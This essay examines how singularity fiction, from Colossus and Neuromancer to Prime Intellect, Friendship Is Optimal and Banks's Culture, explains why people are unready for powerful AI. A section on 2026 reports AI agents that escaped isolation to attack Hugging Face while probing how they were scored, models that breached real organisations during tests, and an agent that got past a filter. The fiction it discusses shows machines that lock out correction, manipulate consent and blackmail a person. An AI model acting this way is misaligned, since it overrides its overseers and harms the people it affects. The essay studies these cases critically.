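Readers can test a story's explanation for why its characters are not ready by imagining competent people in their place with the same information. If those people would have acted in much the same way, the danger comes from the situation, and readers can imagine getting caught in it. If any sensible person would have done better, readers can blame the characters and assume that they themselves would have been ready.

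### A computer with no off switch

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives a computer complete control of its nuclear weapons. Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) tells much the same story. Frame Rated's *COLOSSUS* describes the opening, in which the designer, Charles Forbin, walks alone through the vast machine, switches it on with a hand-held device and closes a bomb-proof hatch behind him. Colossus lies deep inside the Rocky Mountains, with its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat. The Kirkus review of the novel quotes the claim that "no human being can touch Colossus".

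The government has good reasons to seal the computer. If anyone could switch Colossus off, an enemy could win a war by reaching the switch, and the missiles would no longer deter anybody. The novel includes this risk, since one of the project's senior mathematicians is a Soviet spy. People also panic and lose their tempers. In a speech reproduced in Sci Fi Film Fiesta's blog post *colossus forbin project 1970* (2020), the President praises Colossus because it "knows no fear, no hate, no envy". Sealing the computer protects it from all these people, but it also means that Forbin can't get in.

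Almost at once, Colossus announces that there is another system, a similar computer called Guardian that the Soviet Union has secretly built. Colossus demands a link to it. The President agrees because he hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do, and his advisers believe they can stop Colossus from sending secrets. The two computers begin with simple multiplication but soon reach mathematics that nobody in the room can follow. One onlooker compares it to five years at Caltech in fifteen seconds. The computers then invent a language of their own.

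When the two governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile at the other's country. The governments restore the link, and Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the other missile destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town. The public loses the one clear warning it might have had, because the Americans tell the press that a test missile went off course and destroyed itself, and the Soviets say that a meteorite hit the town.

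Forbin's side is then quite clever. He persuades Colossus to allow him private evenings with a colleague who pretends to be his mistress so that she can carry messages. Both governments begin replacing the missiles' detonators with fakes during routine maintenance, a plan that should take three years. Colossus watches them and eventually sets off two missiles as punishment. Better conspirators might have lasted longer, but they would still have had to disarm the missiles within sight of the computer that controlled them.

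Jones and Sargent both give good reason to think that even competent people might have sealed Colossus, because the Soviets did the same with their machine. Two teams that share no plans and distrust each other reach the same decision for the same reasons, which makes it much harder to blame on one foolish president. In the novel, Forbin has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but the President brushes them aside. In the film, Forbin assures the public that Colossus can't think for itself, even though he is the person best placed to warn them.

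Forbin's haste in sealing the machine is harder to defend than the seal itself. He closes the hatch on the day he switches the machine on, so nobody can get back inside once its first real test begins. Soon afterwards, his staff find that its computing power has increased about two-hundredfold. A few months' trial with the hatch open would probably have revealed this, and the Americans had time for one, because they believed they were years ahead of the Soviets.

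SF Encyclopedia's entry on *Colossus, the Forbin Project* calls the computer "emotionless, arrogant" and contrasts it with the neurotic HAL of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The government chose Colossus for its lack of emotion. At the end of the film, Colossus tells Forbin that he will come to love it, and he answers "Never!", while the last word of the novel is "Never?"

### Police who do their job

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), an agency has the job of keeping machines from becoming too intelligent. Its officers, the Turing police, are named after Alan Turing (Brians, *William Gibson*, 2016). They forbid self-improvement, the step on which Good's argument depends. The Dixie Flatline, a recording of a dead hacker, tells the hero, Case, that every AI has "an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead". He says an AI can write cookbooks, but the police will wipe it as soon as it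 starts to work out how to make itself smarter.

Wintermute is an AI owned by the Tessier-Ashpools, a rich, half-mad family. It is half of a larger mind, and the woman who planned both halves gave it a compulsion to join the other, Neuromancer. Its restraints are well designed. The halves can't join until somebody says a password at a terminal in the family's home, and Wintermute can't learn the password even if someone tells it. It also can't open a mechanical lock.

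Wintermute therefore hires people. Case was a brilliant hacker until a former employer damaged his nervous system to punish him for stealing. Wintermute has a clinic repair him, and has sacs of poison placed in his blood that will cripple him again if he doesn't finish the job. He and the others go after the password because they want money, health or revenge. None of them needs to care what happens when the two halves join, and for most of the book Case doesn't know that joining them is the purpose of the job.

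The Turing police are good at their work. Brians notes that Case's surgery was so far ahead of its time that the illegal clinic grew rich from what it learned, which helped the officers find him. They arrest him and tell him what he is really doing. One of them, Michèle, accuses him of not caring about his species, in a speech about "pacts with demons" that George Mason University's *Neuromancer Part 4* quotes. Then they walk him across a bridge, and Wintermute kills them with a small aircraft and a gardening robot.

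Competent officers who knew that an AI was behind the crime might have kept away from anything it could steer. Failing to do so was a mistake, though an easy one to make on a space station where robots do the gardening. Avoiding it would have saved their lives but might not have stopped Wintermute, because the police watch machines and Wintermute's plan consists of ordinary crimes that people commit for their own reasons. If the police had caught Case in the first chapter, Wintermute could have hired another hacker.

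In *Neuromancer*, the police fail to stop the two halves of an AI from joining, but Gibson doesn't show that the failure mattered. When Case asks the new mind how things are different, it answers, "Things are things." It has also found another mind of its kind near Alpha Centauri. Case goes back to work, and the novel leaves open whether the police were right about the danger.

### A ban that comes afterwards

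In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), people destroyed their thinking machines in the Butlerian Jihad, thousands of years before the novel begins, and forbade anyone to build another. An old woman from a powerful religious order explains the ban to the young hero. She says people had handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this only allowed "other men with machines" to enslave them.

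That explanation is brief but convincing. The owners of the machines gained power over everybody else, so anyone who could get a machine had a reason to, and anyone who refused one risked being controlled by somebody who accepted. A society of competent people could easily have done the same.

Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson gave a different account in *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), in which the last free humans fight machines that rule most of the known universe. The machines took over because a lazy tyrant called Xerxes let a computer do too much of his work. A more diligent tyrant might have prevented the takeover, so the longer book gives the weaker reason, even though it has far more room for an explanation.

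Vinge thought that competition would defeat any ban, but Herbert's has lasted for thousands of years. It lasts partly because it has the force of a religious commandment. Herbert also gives his characters substitutes for the banned machines. Schools train human calculators from childhood, and pilots use a drug to guide starships. A ruler who obeys the ban doesn't fall far behind one who breaks it, which removes much of the temptation that worried Vinge.

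Herbert says very little about the people who lived before the Jihad, so a reader can't judge whether they ignored good advice. The story is easy to believe in one respect, because many real safety rules do follow accidents. But it requires an accident that leaves enough people alive to make the rule, and stories with a faster takeoff don't include one.

### No time to do anything

In the back story of Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003), nobody has a chance to prepare for the singularity, which, according to Strange Horizons, happens so quickly that humanity isn't aware of it. One day in the later twenty-first century, nine-tenths of Earth's more than ten billion people disappear at once. The survivors find messages from the mind responsible, the Eschaton, which says that it isn't their god and that they must not interfere with cause and effect in its past. About a century later, the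 first starship travellers discover that the Eschaton sent the missing people to settle other planets, and sent them back in time by one year for each light-year they travelled.

Nobody can go back and undo the damage either. According to Fourmilab, the Eschaton forbids, for example, travelling to a time before it existed to prevent the singularity. It punishes such attempts by throwing objects at planets at nearly the speed of light or by making stars explode. Stross needed this rule because he wanted faster-than-light ships, which under known physics would also allow time travel and so ruin his plot.

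Stross's explanation passes the test of whether competent people would have done the same, because nobody could have done anything. It isn't very persuasive, though, because the characters make no decision for readers to judge. The Eschaton works very well as a device for scattering human beings across the galaxy before the first chapter.

Stross tells a second, much better story about unreadiness in the same book. One of the scattered colonies has grown into the New Republic, an empire that holds most of its people to nineteenth-century technology. Many of its founders came from eastern Europe and remembered what sudden economic change had done to families there after communism fell. They wanted everyone to have a secure place in society, so after a civil war the winners destroyed their only "cornucopia machine", a device that can make almost anything. The policy was harsh, but people who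 had lived through such a collapse might reasonably have chosen it.

Then the Festival, a travelling civilisation of uploads (human-like minds that run on computers), reaches one of the Republic's outlying planets. It drops telephones from the sky and offers anyone who answers whatever they want in exchange for something it hasn't heard before. An exiled revolutionary trades a political essay for a cornucopia machine. Within days nobody on the planet needs money, and soon nobody needs the government or the revolution. People have no practice at coping with sudden change because the Republic's policy had protected them from it.

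The Republic also had warnings. A United Nations agent says that her side had spent forty years telling the Republic's leaders that they couldn't keep information out for ever. Inside the navy, a captain called Mirsky tried to alert the Admiralty to weapons that copy themselves, and he believes that this is why he wasn't promoted. Other officers could see that speaking up had hurt his career. When the fleet arrives to fight the Festival, weapons of this kind eat its ships.

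The admiral in command has dementia and believes that he is pregnant with an elephant. This is funny, but it weakens the story a little, because readers can blame the defeat on him. Mirsky's missed promotion is a more convincing explanation, since a sane admiral would have had to deal with the same Admiralty.

### One man and one line of code

*Utopia: The First Awakening*, a novel Alan Safahi discussed in September 2026, seems to blame everything on one person. A superintelligence called Hexelon runs a paradise, including its factories, power grids, hospitals and street robots. Its code contains an instruction to wait for human approval. Eli Haman, a brilliant, wounded man, replaces this with an instruction to proceed. He is pleased with his work and goes to bed. Before he wakes, robots have cut the power across a continent.

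Safahi (2026), in *Please Don't Let the AI Read This*, wrote his account of the plot after a researcher resigned from a leading AI laboratory with a warning that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Sensible people kept asking Safahi how a computer with no hands could kill anybody. His answer lists five things that the disaster needed:

1. People had connected robots and sensors to the computer because this made life smoother.
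2. Nobody checked its factories, although the construction logs were there to read.
3. It was patient enough to wait months for the right moment.
4. It had a very good understanding of human behaviour.
5. Somebody had to remove the line that made it wait for permission.

Haman comes last on the list, and applying the test to him raises questions about everyone else. Why could one man change that line without a second person approving it? Who was supposed to read the logs? Competent managers would have arranged these things differently unless they also had a reason not to, and Safahi supplies one when he warns against removing the human from the process merely "because the human is slow". If every approval delays the trains and the hospitals, people will keep proposing to drop the requirement, and a committee may one day vote for the change that Haman makes in secret.

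This would have been a better explanation than Haman. The later attacks in the novel already depend more on ordinary negligence than on villainy. In one of them, tiny machines damage water plants and hospital generators so slightly that the automatic systems treat the faults as normal wear and book an inspection for two weeks later. That delay is reasonable for a small fault, but the damage becomes permanent in about ninety hours.

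When the humans eventually try to cut the whole network, they succeed within about two minutes. But Hexelon has already stored its orders in ten thousand separate machines, which then act without it. By then, the plan no longer depends on Haman.

### In defence of fools and villains

The test favours stories in which sensible people have reasons to do dangerous things, but simpler plots with a single culprit also have strengths. A novel needs somebody to follow, and one villain allows nasty, memorable details that a committee doesn't, such as Haman going to bed pleased with himself. Security engineers also take the single insider seriously, because one person with the right access can do serious harm. A plot with one culprit is believable when the author explains how he got that access and why nobody noticed.

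Making every character stupid works in satire. Clever people often produce foolish results together, and a comic writer can show this by giving the whole group's foolishness to one ridiculous admiral. People laughing at a satire aren't estimating how likely its events are. In a serious story, however, a general who ignores an obvious alarm mostly reminds the audience that the author needed him to ignore it.

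When a singularity comes without warning, the author can skip the event and ask how people live afterwards, as Stross does. Leaving out the warning may also be honest, because a real danger might not come with one. If an author always includes a warning, readers may become too confident that they will get one.

Putting better people in charge wouldn't have helped much in *Colossus*, though the culprit and the fool make it look like an easy remedy. A wiser president would still have faced the Soviet Union and had a spy among the mathematicians, so he would have needed an agreement with his rival as well as good judgement.

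### What the laboratories did in 2026

Events in 2026 tested how informed people behave when machines get out of control, though no superintelligence appeared. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had already published a warning. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) treated that model, as a precaution, as the company's first with a "High" level of hacking ability. The company's written safety framework defined such levels and set out what to do about them.

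On 11–13 July, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated independently and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how their work was scored.

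The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. Laboratories run such tests partly to find out whether a model is safe to release, so a precaution led to the accident, as in *Colossus*. The start of *A Fire Upon the Deep* is an even closer match, because careful researchers rely on a network they wrongly believe is safe. Anadolu Agency reported similar accidents at Anthropic in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), saying that the company's models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly.

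Competent people with the same information might not have done better. They would certainly have wanted to isolate the agents, but OpenAI believed it had done that. They would also have wanted to know about other laboratories' accidents. Anthropic's went back to April, but the company didn't disclose them until 30 July, more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, so the public record couldn't have warned OpenAI in time. The intelligence officers in Vinge's *Rainbows End* have a similar problem, because each knows only part of what is going on.

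Other explanations from fiction don't fit the year's events well. Nobody has identified an Eli Haman who changed one line. People also had time to respond, although OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the attack to recognise its own agents. There were also no Turing police for the machines to outwit. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Gizmodo reported in October that Trump had named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", but the appointment doesn't make the accord legally binding.

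Competition is easier to document. In February, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning resembles Vinge's. But in August, the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

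In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter and questioned a chatbot outside the company, and OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had also paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. Press Trust of India linked this second pause to the agent that got past the filter, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model didn't reliably keep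 to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

Several fictional developers do stop. The NSA managers in *True Names* and Vergil Ulam's employers in *Blood Music* both order an end to dangerous work, but in each story some of it survives and gets loose. Miles Dyson, in *Terminator 2*, helps to blow up his own laboratory, but he has unusually good information about what his processor will lead to, because a robot from the future has told him.

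Dyson's sacrifice in *Terminator 2* seems to prevent the war, but it happens anyway in the next film. Writers have an obvious reason to do this, since there would be little plot if the project stayed cancelled.

A temporary pause is much harder to find. None of these developers stops, improves the safeguards and then goes back to work, as OpenAI did in August. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" for hacking ability, the level above "High", and two days later it began to release a restricted version to selected customers. The agent got past the filter seventeen days after that. Those weeks could make good material for a novel, because the people involved were competent, had already stopped once, knew exactly what had gone wrong in July, and had customers waiting.

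## What if the machine does what it was told?

In one group of singularity stories, people lose control to a machine that does what they asked and doesn't try to escape. Filters, sealed hatches and police are no help, because they exist to stop a machine from doing something its makers have forbidden. The plot is much older than computers. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and when his wish was granted, his food turned to gold too. In these stories the wish is an instruction to a machine, and the result affects everyone.

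### A free trial

The model for such stories is Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published in Astounding Science Fiction in 1947. Its hero, Underhill, sells household robots in a small town and is behind on his loans. He finds that a new showroom has opened on a vacant block, run without human staff by small, graceful black robots called humanoids. Their motto is "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm." A single brain on a distant planet, Wing IV, senses and acts through all of them. The next morning, a humanoid asks Underhill to sign over his property in exchange for its services, explaining that people no longer need to look after themselves.

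Williamson makes the takeover look like ordinary business. Every home gets a free trial. One of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his own humanoid has told him that he no longer needs to work. The bank, impressed by the newcomers' large deposit, refuses Underhill another loan. He is so upset that he drives through a red light, and a humanoid temporarily helping the police stops him. Instead of fining him, it explains that driving is much too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

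Driving does kill people, so the robot is only keeping its promise. But the same reasoning applies to almost everything Underhill likes. Early in the story he mends a sagging screen door with a hammer and nails, whistling, and it is the one job that makes him happy all day. A hammer can hurt you too. His daughter, who hoped to be a great musician, gives up because she will never play as well as the machines do. As Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* describes it, the robots end up forbidding whatever is dangerous, exciting or new. (The same review finds Williamson's later novel about them more hopeful.)

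Objecting doesn't help, because the humanoids also exist to make people happy, and they treat an objector's unhappiness as a medical problem. According to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, they operate on people's brains to remove the impulse to rebel and even the memory of having rebelled. Underhill's lodger, a sick old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids and has been running from them for nearly fifty years. In Writing Atlas' account, *With Folded Hands*, the two men build a device to switch off the humanoids' directive from a distance, but it fails. After treating Sledge, the humanoids say that a brain tumour had made him believe he was their creator, and Underhill learns to say that he is happy.

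The fault is in the humanoids' slogan, which names three duties but doesn't say which comes first when they conflict. Nearly everything people do carries some risk, so if guarding them comes first, the humanoids will hardly ever have to obey. Tangent Online's *Dimension X*, a piece on a radio version of the story, instead describes the humanoids as taking their slogan "much too seriously", which must be how it feels to Underhill.

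In Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, Sledge wanted to prevent war, and he built the system so that nobody could tamper with its directive. This was a sensible precaution against generals, but it also prevented anyone from correcting his wording. According to an encyclopedia article on the story, Williamson wrote it with Hiroshima in mind, worried that well-intentioned inventions might prove disastrous in the long run.

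### Three laws and a dying woman

Troynovant points out that the humanoids' motto makes the same basic points as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Those laws appear by name in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, the novel in which a computer gains control over matter in one afternoon. Williams has an earlier machine by the same inventor, Lawrence, explain them to a reporter:

1. A robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.
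2. It must obey human beings, unless they tell it to harm someone.
3. It must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the first two laws.

The Third Law sets off the events of the afternoon when Prime Intellect gains its power. The company that paid for Prime Intellect plans to shut it down within two months, because a computer that won't kill is useless to the military. Prime Intellect has so far given little attention to the strange physics of its own chips. When it learns that its existence and Lawrence's job are at risk, it looks for a discovery valuable enough to save them and finds one that lets it move matter at a distance.

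Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and has cancer in every organ, is in a hospital nearby. Her nurse has been stealing her morphine for years to trade for cocaine, so her chart shows a tolerance for the drug that she doesn't have. Another nurse gives her a dose based on the chart, and her heart stops. A week earlier, Prime Intellect couldn't have helped her, so the First Law's ban on allowing harm "through inaction" wouldn't have applied. Now it can restart her heart from across the valley, and the First Law requires it to do so.

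The machine removes the morphine and the tumours, reads a medical encyclopaedia, and discovers that Caroline's remaining problem is old age. Everyone else on the planet is old or soon will be, so the rule that required the machine to save one patient now requires it to abolish death. In the jacket copy, Williams blames the mistake on Lawrence not realising how much harm his creation could perceive.

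The safeguards that Lawrence dictates that afternoon can't prevent this. He makes altering people without their permission a violation of "severity two", but causing a death is severity one, and the program doesn't allow any other violation to be as serious. Prime Intellect therefore overrides his new rule whenever it thinks a life is at stake, which is nearly all the time. While it is working on Caroline, it also locks him out of the tool he uses to change its mind. After that, as Williams has him explain, he can look at its reasoning but can't correct it.

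With death gone, the Second Law has almost unlimited scope. Prime Intellect moves everybody into a world that it runs itself and gives them whatever they order. Some people become animals, and some give up their bodies. Caroline, young again and furious, becomes one of the "Death Jockeys", who arrange violent deaths for themselves. Prime Intellect revives them each time, as the First Law requires. She can order anything except an end to the arrangement. Other people tell the machine to stimulate one neuron after another until they find the ones that produce pleasure, and then never do anything else. Lawrence had forbidden it to interpret the contents of people's minds, but stimulating a neuron is only a physical act at a particular spot, so the ban doesn't apply.

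The laws protect only human beings, and Lawrence had defined "human" to exclude animals and aliens. Prime Intellect finds four hundred inhabited worlds and shuts them all down because there is a very small chance that their inhabitants will one day do very great harm to people.

During the publicity tour, a gunman fires at Lawrence in a television studio, and Prime Intellect afterwards refuses to appear beside him on stage. When he says he'll order it to, it answers that it can't obey. He considers removing the link it has made between live television and snipers, but he is too proud of its first independent act. The machine has overruled its maker for his own good, which is a warning, but Lawrence takes it as proof that the safeguards work, and in a narrow sense he is right.

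### Arguing with the arithmetic

Six hundred years later, Caroline gets a chance to argue with Prime Intellect about all this. Lawrence has shown her how it weighs a decision. For each possible act, it calculates an "action potential":

action potential = harm from acting ÷ harm from not acting

Prime Intellect leaves things alone unless the number falls below one, in which case it has to act. Lawrence uses a screen to show the number for undoing the whole change, and Caroline starts talking.

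| What Prime Intellect hears | Action potential |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4.6 |
| Caroline hasn't been human since the change, because she has nothing to struggle for | 3.8 |
| It is too late for some people to become human again | 3.2 |
| More people will fall into the pleasure trap, and the machine will have to help them | 2.8 |
| Everybody will fall into it eventually | 1.4 |
| The change will therefore cause more death than it prevented | 1.12 |
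| Lawrence agrees with her | 1.002 |
| Lawrence orders it to start on his own pleasure centre | 0.999 |

She succeeds because Prime Intellect has never settled what a human being is. Once people could change their bodies, it couldn't identify them by shape or DNA, and Lawrence thinks it fell back on treating a human as "an information structure that gives it stuff to do". Caroline objects that this is circular, because the machine is supposed to do things for humans but counts whatever it does things for as human. If the people in the pleasure trap are no longer human, Prime Intellect has allowed them to die.

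Her claim that everybody will end up there assumes, without saying so, that the yearly risk of falling into the trap never drops. If one free person in a thousand falls in each year, about 55 per cent of people are still free after 600 years, but only about one in 22,000 is after 10,000 years. If the risk stays at that level for ever, she is right. But if the people most likely to try it do so early and the rest learn from them, the risk could shrink towards nothing, and some people might stay out for ever. Neither Lawrence nor the machine raises this possibility.

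Prime Intellect no longer has the resources to undo the change, so it can't act on its conclusion, and it breaks down. In an essay on the novel, Williams says its instructions were flawed because the Three Laws don't distinguish between short-term tasks and an overall purpose, and because they concern what people want at the moment. He thinks that might be adequate for a machine whose job is to hold a convincing conversation, but not for one with godlike power.

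### Why nobody has to be wicked

In both stories, the maker's defences work. Nobody steals the humanoids or turns them into soldiers. Lawrence keeps his source code secret so that the military can't remove the Three Laws, and the military never does. People are unready because of an instruction that somebody wrote before the machine had any power, when the instruction sounded kind and did no damage.

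A machine that follows an instruction already has a motive, so the writer doesn't have to invent a grudge for it. Each step can follow from the one before, and the machine can stay polite throughout, which makes Williamson's humanoids much more frightening than a robot that shouts.

The weakness of these stories is that the author also chose the machine's instruction, and readers may feel that they could have written a better one. A good story of this kind still works when they try to improve it. If the humanoids guarded people only against serious harm, they would still take away the cars. If they put obedience first, they would commit murder for the first man who ordered it. If they had to ask permission, the result would depend heavily on how they asked.

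*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a piece of fan fiction by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, is about that last possibility. It is set around an online game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. Hanna, who runs the games company, builds an AI to play the ponies' ruler, Princess Celestia, and tells it to satisfy human values "through friendship and ponies". She is one of the more careful AI makers in this kind of fiction. She wants to build hers first because she fears that somebody else will use her research to build a worse one, and she forbids it to alter people's minds without their consent.

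Celestia works out that it can satisfy people best by uploading them into the game, where they live as ponies. Uploading destroys the original brain and requires the person's agreement, so Celestia becomes extremely good at persuasion, using what it knows about each player to find the argument that will move them. As more people leave, jobs and friends disappear, and those who remain have less and less reason to stay.

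Celestia follows Hanna's rule exactly and never uploads anyone who hasn't said yes. But the rule doesn't limit what Celestia may do to get that yes. The humanoids perform surgery on people who refuse, which any reader will condemn. Celestia mostly uses conversation, and the people it persuades really are happy afterwards, so it's harder to say when it wronged them. One answer is that a choice means little when one party arranges both the arguments and the alternatives. Celestia doesn't need to lie to people, because it can also empty the towns they would otherwise stay in.

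The word "human" causes trouble here as well. When Celestia expands into space, it takes apart inhabited worlds whose people don't meet the definition it was given.

In Greg Egan's "Crystal Nights" (2008), the artificial minds start with no instruction to follow. Daniel Cliff, who is extremely rich, wants to have such minds before his rivals do, and he breeds them in a simulated world on a very fast computer. The cleverer creatures survive and vast numbers of others die, and a researcher he hopes to hire turns him down because of those deaths. Once the creatures can think and talk, he wants them to work on problems in his world and gives them the means to study its physics. They learn enough to make a universe of their own, and they leave in it.

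Cliff selected his creatures for their ability to solve hard problems in a harsh world, and he got that ability. He hadn't considered that he was the worst of those problems. He never bred them to want what he wanted, and by the time he hoped for their help, he had given them good reason to leave. Lawrence's failure is slightly different, because his machine keeps serving him whether he likes it or not. In both cases, stronger containment would only have delayed the result.

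### Surely it would know what they meant

Most of these plots face an obvious objection. A computer that can correct quantum mechanics in a minute and take over the universe can surely work out that Lawrence didn't want anyone to shut down four hundred inhabited worlds. The objection is fair when the machine simply mistakes the meaning of a request, because a mind that misunderstands ordinary requests shouldn't be able to outwit the people who make them.

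The usual reply is that a machine can understand an intention without being moved by it. Lawrence tells Caroline that the Three Laws are something like the machine's sex drive. People know that the human sex drive evolved because it led to children, but knowing this doesn't change what they desire, and they use contraception anyway. Prime Intellect could probably describe accurately what Lawrence had hoped for. But he has often tried and failed to convince it that it is wrong about the aliens, because his hopes matter to it only as far as the laws make them matter.

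People sometimes overstate this reply, which shows only that a very intelligent machine *could* understand its makers and not care, not that a real one would. AI researchers use *alignment* to mean the work of making a system pursue what its makers or users intend. If Lawrence had managed to build a machine that wanted to do what he meant, its intelligence would have been a great help in finding out what that was. The disagreement is about whether people can give a machine that wish, and check that they have succeeded, before it becomes too powerful to correct.

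Intentions also don't cover every case. Sledge was thinking about war when he wrote the directive, and he probably never considered whether a man should be allowed to mend his own screen door. If he didn't, there may be no right answer about what he intended, and a machine that supplies one is making the decision itself.

At the end of *Prime Intellect*, Lawrence and Caroline are in an empty world, apparently mortal again, and discover that another day of life is worth working for. Williams suggests in his essay that instead of breaking down, the machine may have learned that it can't rely on what people think they need, and started giving these two what they really needed. If so, it has finally stopped taking them literally and they are better off, but it has also deceived them completely. A machine that serves people's real needs instead of their words can overrule anything they say, and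 the humanoids would describe their own work in much the same way.

### When people like the result

Other writers have imagined people who change beyond recognition, or hand over control of their world, and are glad they did. In Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction" (1989), a woman hears about the Singularity from a man called Jack and wants nothing to do with it. Over a very long life she accepts one small improvement after another, including a capsule to repair her ageing body and later a link to a computer, which she accepts because it is useful. By the end she has become a mind far larger than any human's, which would have appalled her when she was young, and she still remembers Jack.

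She agrees to each step but never to the whole journey, and her standards shift a little every time. The same could be true of somebody drifting into the pleasure trap in Williams's novel. But after each step Stiegler's heroine still wants other things and can still judge the next offer, whereas the people in the trap have lost all interest in judging anything. Celestia also steers its players towards a chosen end, and nobody does this to Stiegler's heroine. Some people in Stiegler's story rush ahead and die, others are too frightened, and those who come through are cautious without being afraid. This makes readiness a matter of temperament, which is encouraging for cautious people but offers little guidance to a government.

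Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), go further, because their people don't govern the machines at all. The Culture is a civilisation spread across the galaxy, and vastly intelligent machines called Minds run its ships and artificial worlds. It has no money and hardly any laws. People live for centuries, change their bodies as they please, and can leave whenever they like. Unlike Underhill, they are also free to do their own repairs. When the Culture goes to war in the first book, the members who disagree break away and live separately.

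Williams doubts that people could stay happy for long if everything were provided. He had sat in casinos with card counters so skilled that they could hardly hide their boredom while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. He says that winning the first million was an adventure, but the second was a grind. Banks seems to have noticed the same thing, because the hero of *The Player of Games* (1988) is a brilliant games player who is tired of winning. A drone, one of the Culture's smaller machines, tempts him into cheating, then blackmails him into travelling to a cruel empire that chooses its rulers through an enormous game. He plays better than ever, and the empire falls. Readers learn on the last page that the drone had worked for the Culture's secret service all along.

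By most measures, he has gained from the trip, and so have the empire's subjects. The machines still used him for a plan that he didn't know about and couldn't have refused. If we judge only by how people's lives go, being unready hardly harms anyone in the Culture. But it is a harm if we also care whether people could correct the machines' mistakes. Banks's machines sometimes make serious ones. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture meddles in another society to make it fairer and sets off a civil war that kills billions. Williams expects even very powerful machines to make such mistakes, and warns that the possible damage grows in proportion to their power.

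He also says that Lawrence's real failure was to build a machine that prevents him from fixing what is wrong. The Culture's people are better placed than Lawrence because they can argue with the Minds and leave, but they couldn't replace the Minds. They rely on the Minds' generosity with no guarantee that it will last, though they may never need one, since Banks wrote them as kind.

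## Is the singularity a religious or political story in technical form?

The people of Banks's Culture depend on powers that they can't replace and have to trust. Religious believers describe life under God in much the same way, and many workers would describe the economy similarly, though they trust it less. Some critics of the singularity argue that it is a religious hope expressed in computing terms. Others argue that the runaway machine represents markets and corporations, or that talk of superintelligence mostly serves the companies trying to build it.

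### The Rapture for nerds

In *The Cassini Division* (1998), by the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, the singularity is called "the Rapture for nerds", and the phrase became the slogan of critics who see the singularity as a religious story. Many evangelical Christians expect the Rapture, when Christ will suddenly take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind.

MacLeod's heroine, Ellen May Ngwethu, uses the idea to mock the Outwarders, who turned themselves into godlike machine minds. According to Kara.Reviews' *The Cassini Division*, they copied other people's minds by force and made the copies build a wormhole near Jupiter, then fell into a long decline. Ellen belongs to the military force that guards humanity against them. HiLobrow's *Best 1998 Adventures (8)* says her side plans to strike first, although it can't understand what the enemy wants.

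Pawel Frelik, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, calls the slogan "clearly dismissive and ironic". That describes Ellen's attitude, but the Outwarders turn out to be conscious, so the transcendence the slogan mocks is real in this book. The survivors have to decide whether to kill the Outwarders. Shalizi (1999), in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, admitted he had no idea whether Ellen was the saviour of the human race, the biggest mass murderer in history, or both.

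MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. Stross said in *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), an online discussion with readers, that MacLeod had picked it up elsewhere, but he couldn't remember where. Enthusiasts were making similar jokes by 1999. Red Herring (1999), a technology magazine, reported that the Extropians, a group who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, spoke of "the technorapture".

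### A date, a chosen few and no more death

People who compare the singularity to the Rapture usually point out that both have a date, a chosen group, an end to death, and a power that nobody is in a position to judge.

The predicted date is the easiest part of a prophecy to laugh at. The preacher Harold Camping predicted that Judgment Day would fall on 21 May 2011, and people joked about it as the day approached. First Things' *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common* complained that the newspapers and magazines making these jokes treated the singularity with great respect. AI researchers had been wrong about dates too, as Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* describes. Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, predicted human-level AI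 in three to eight years.

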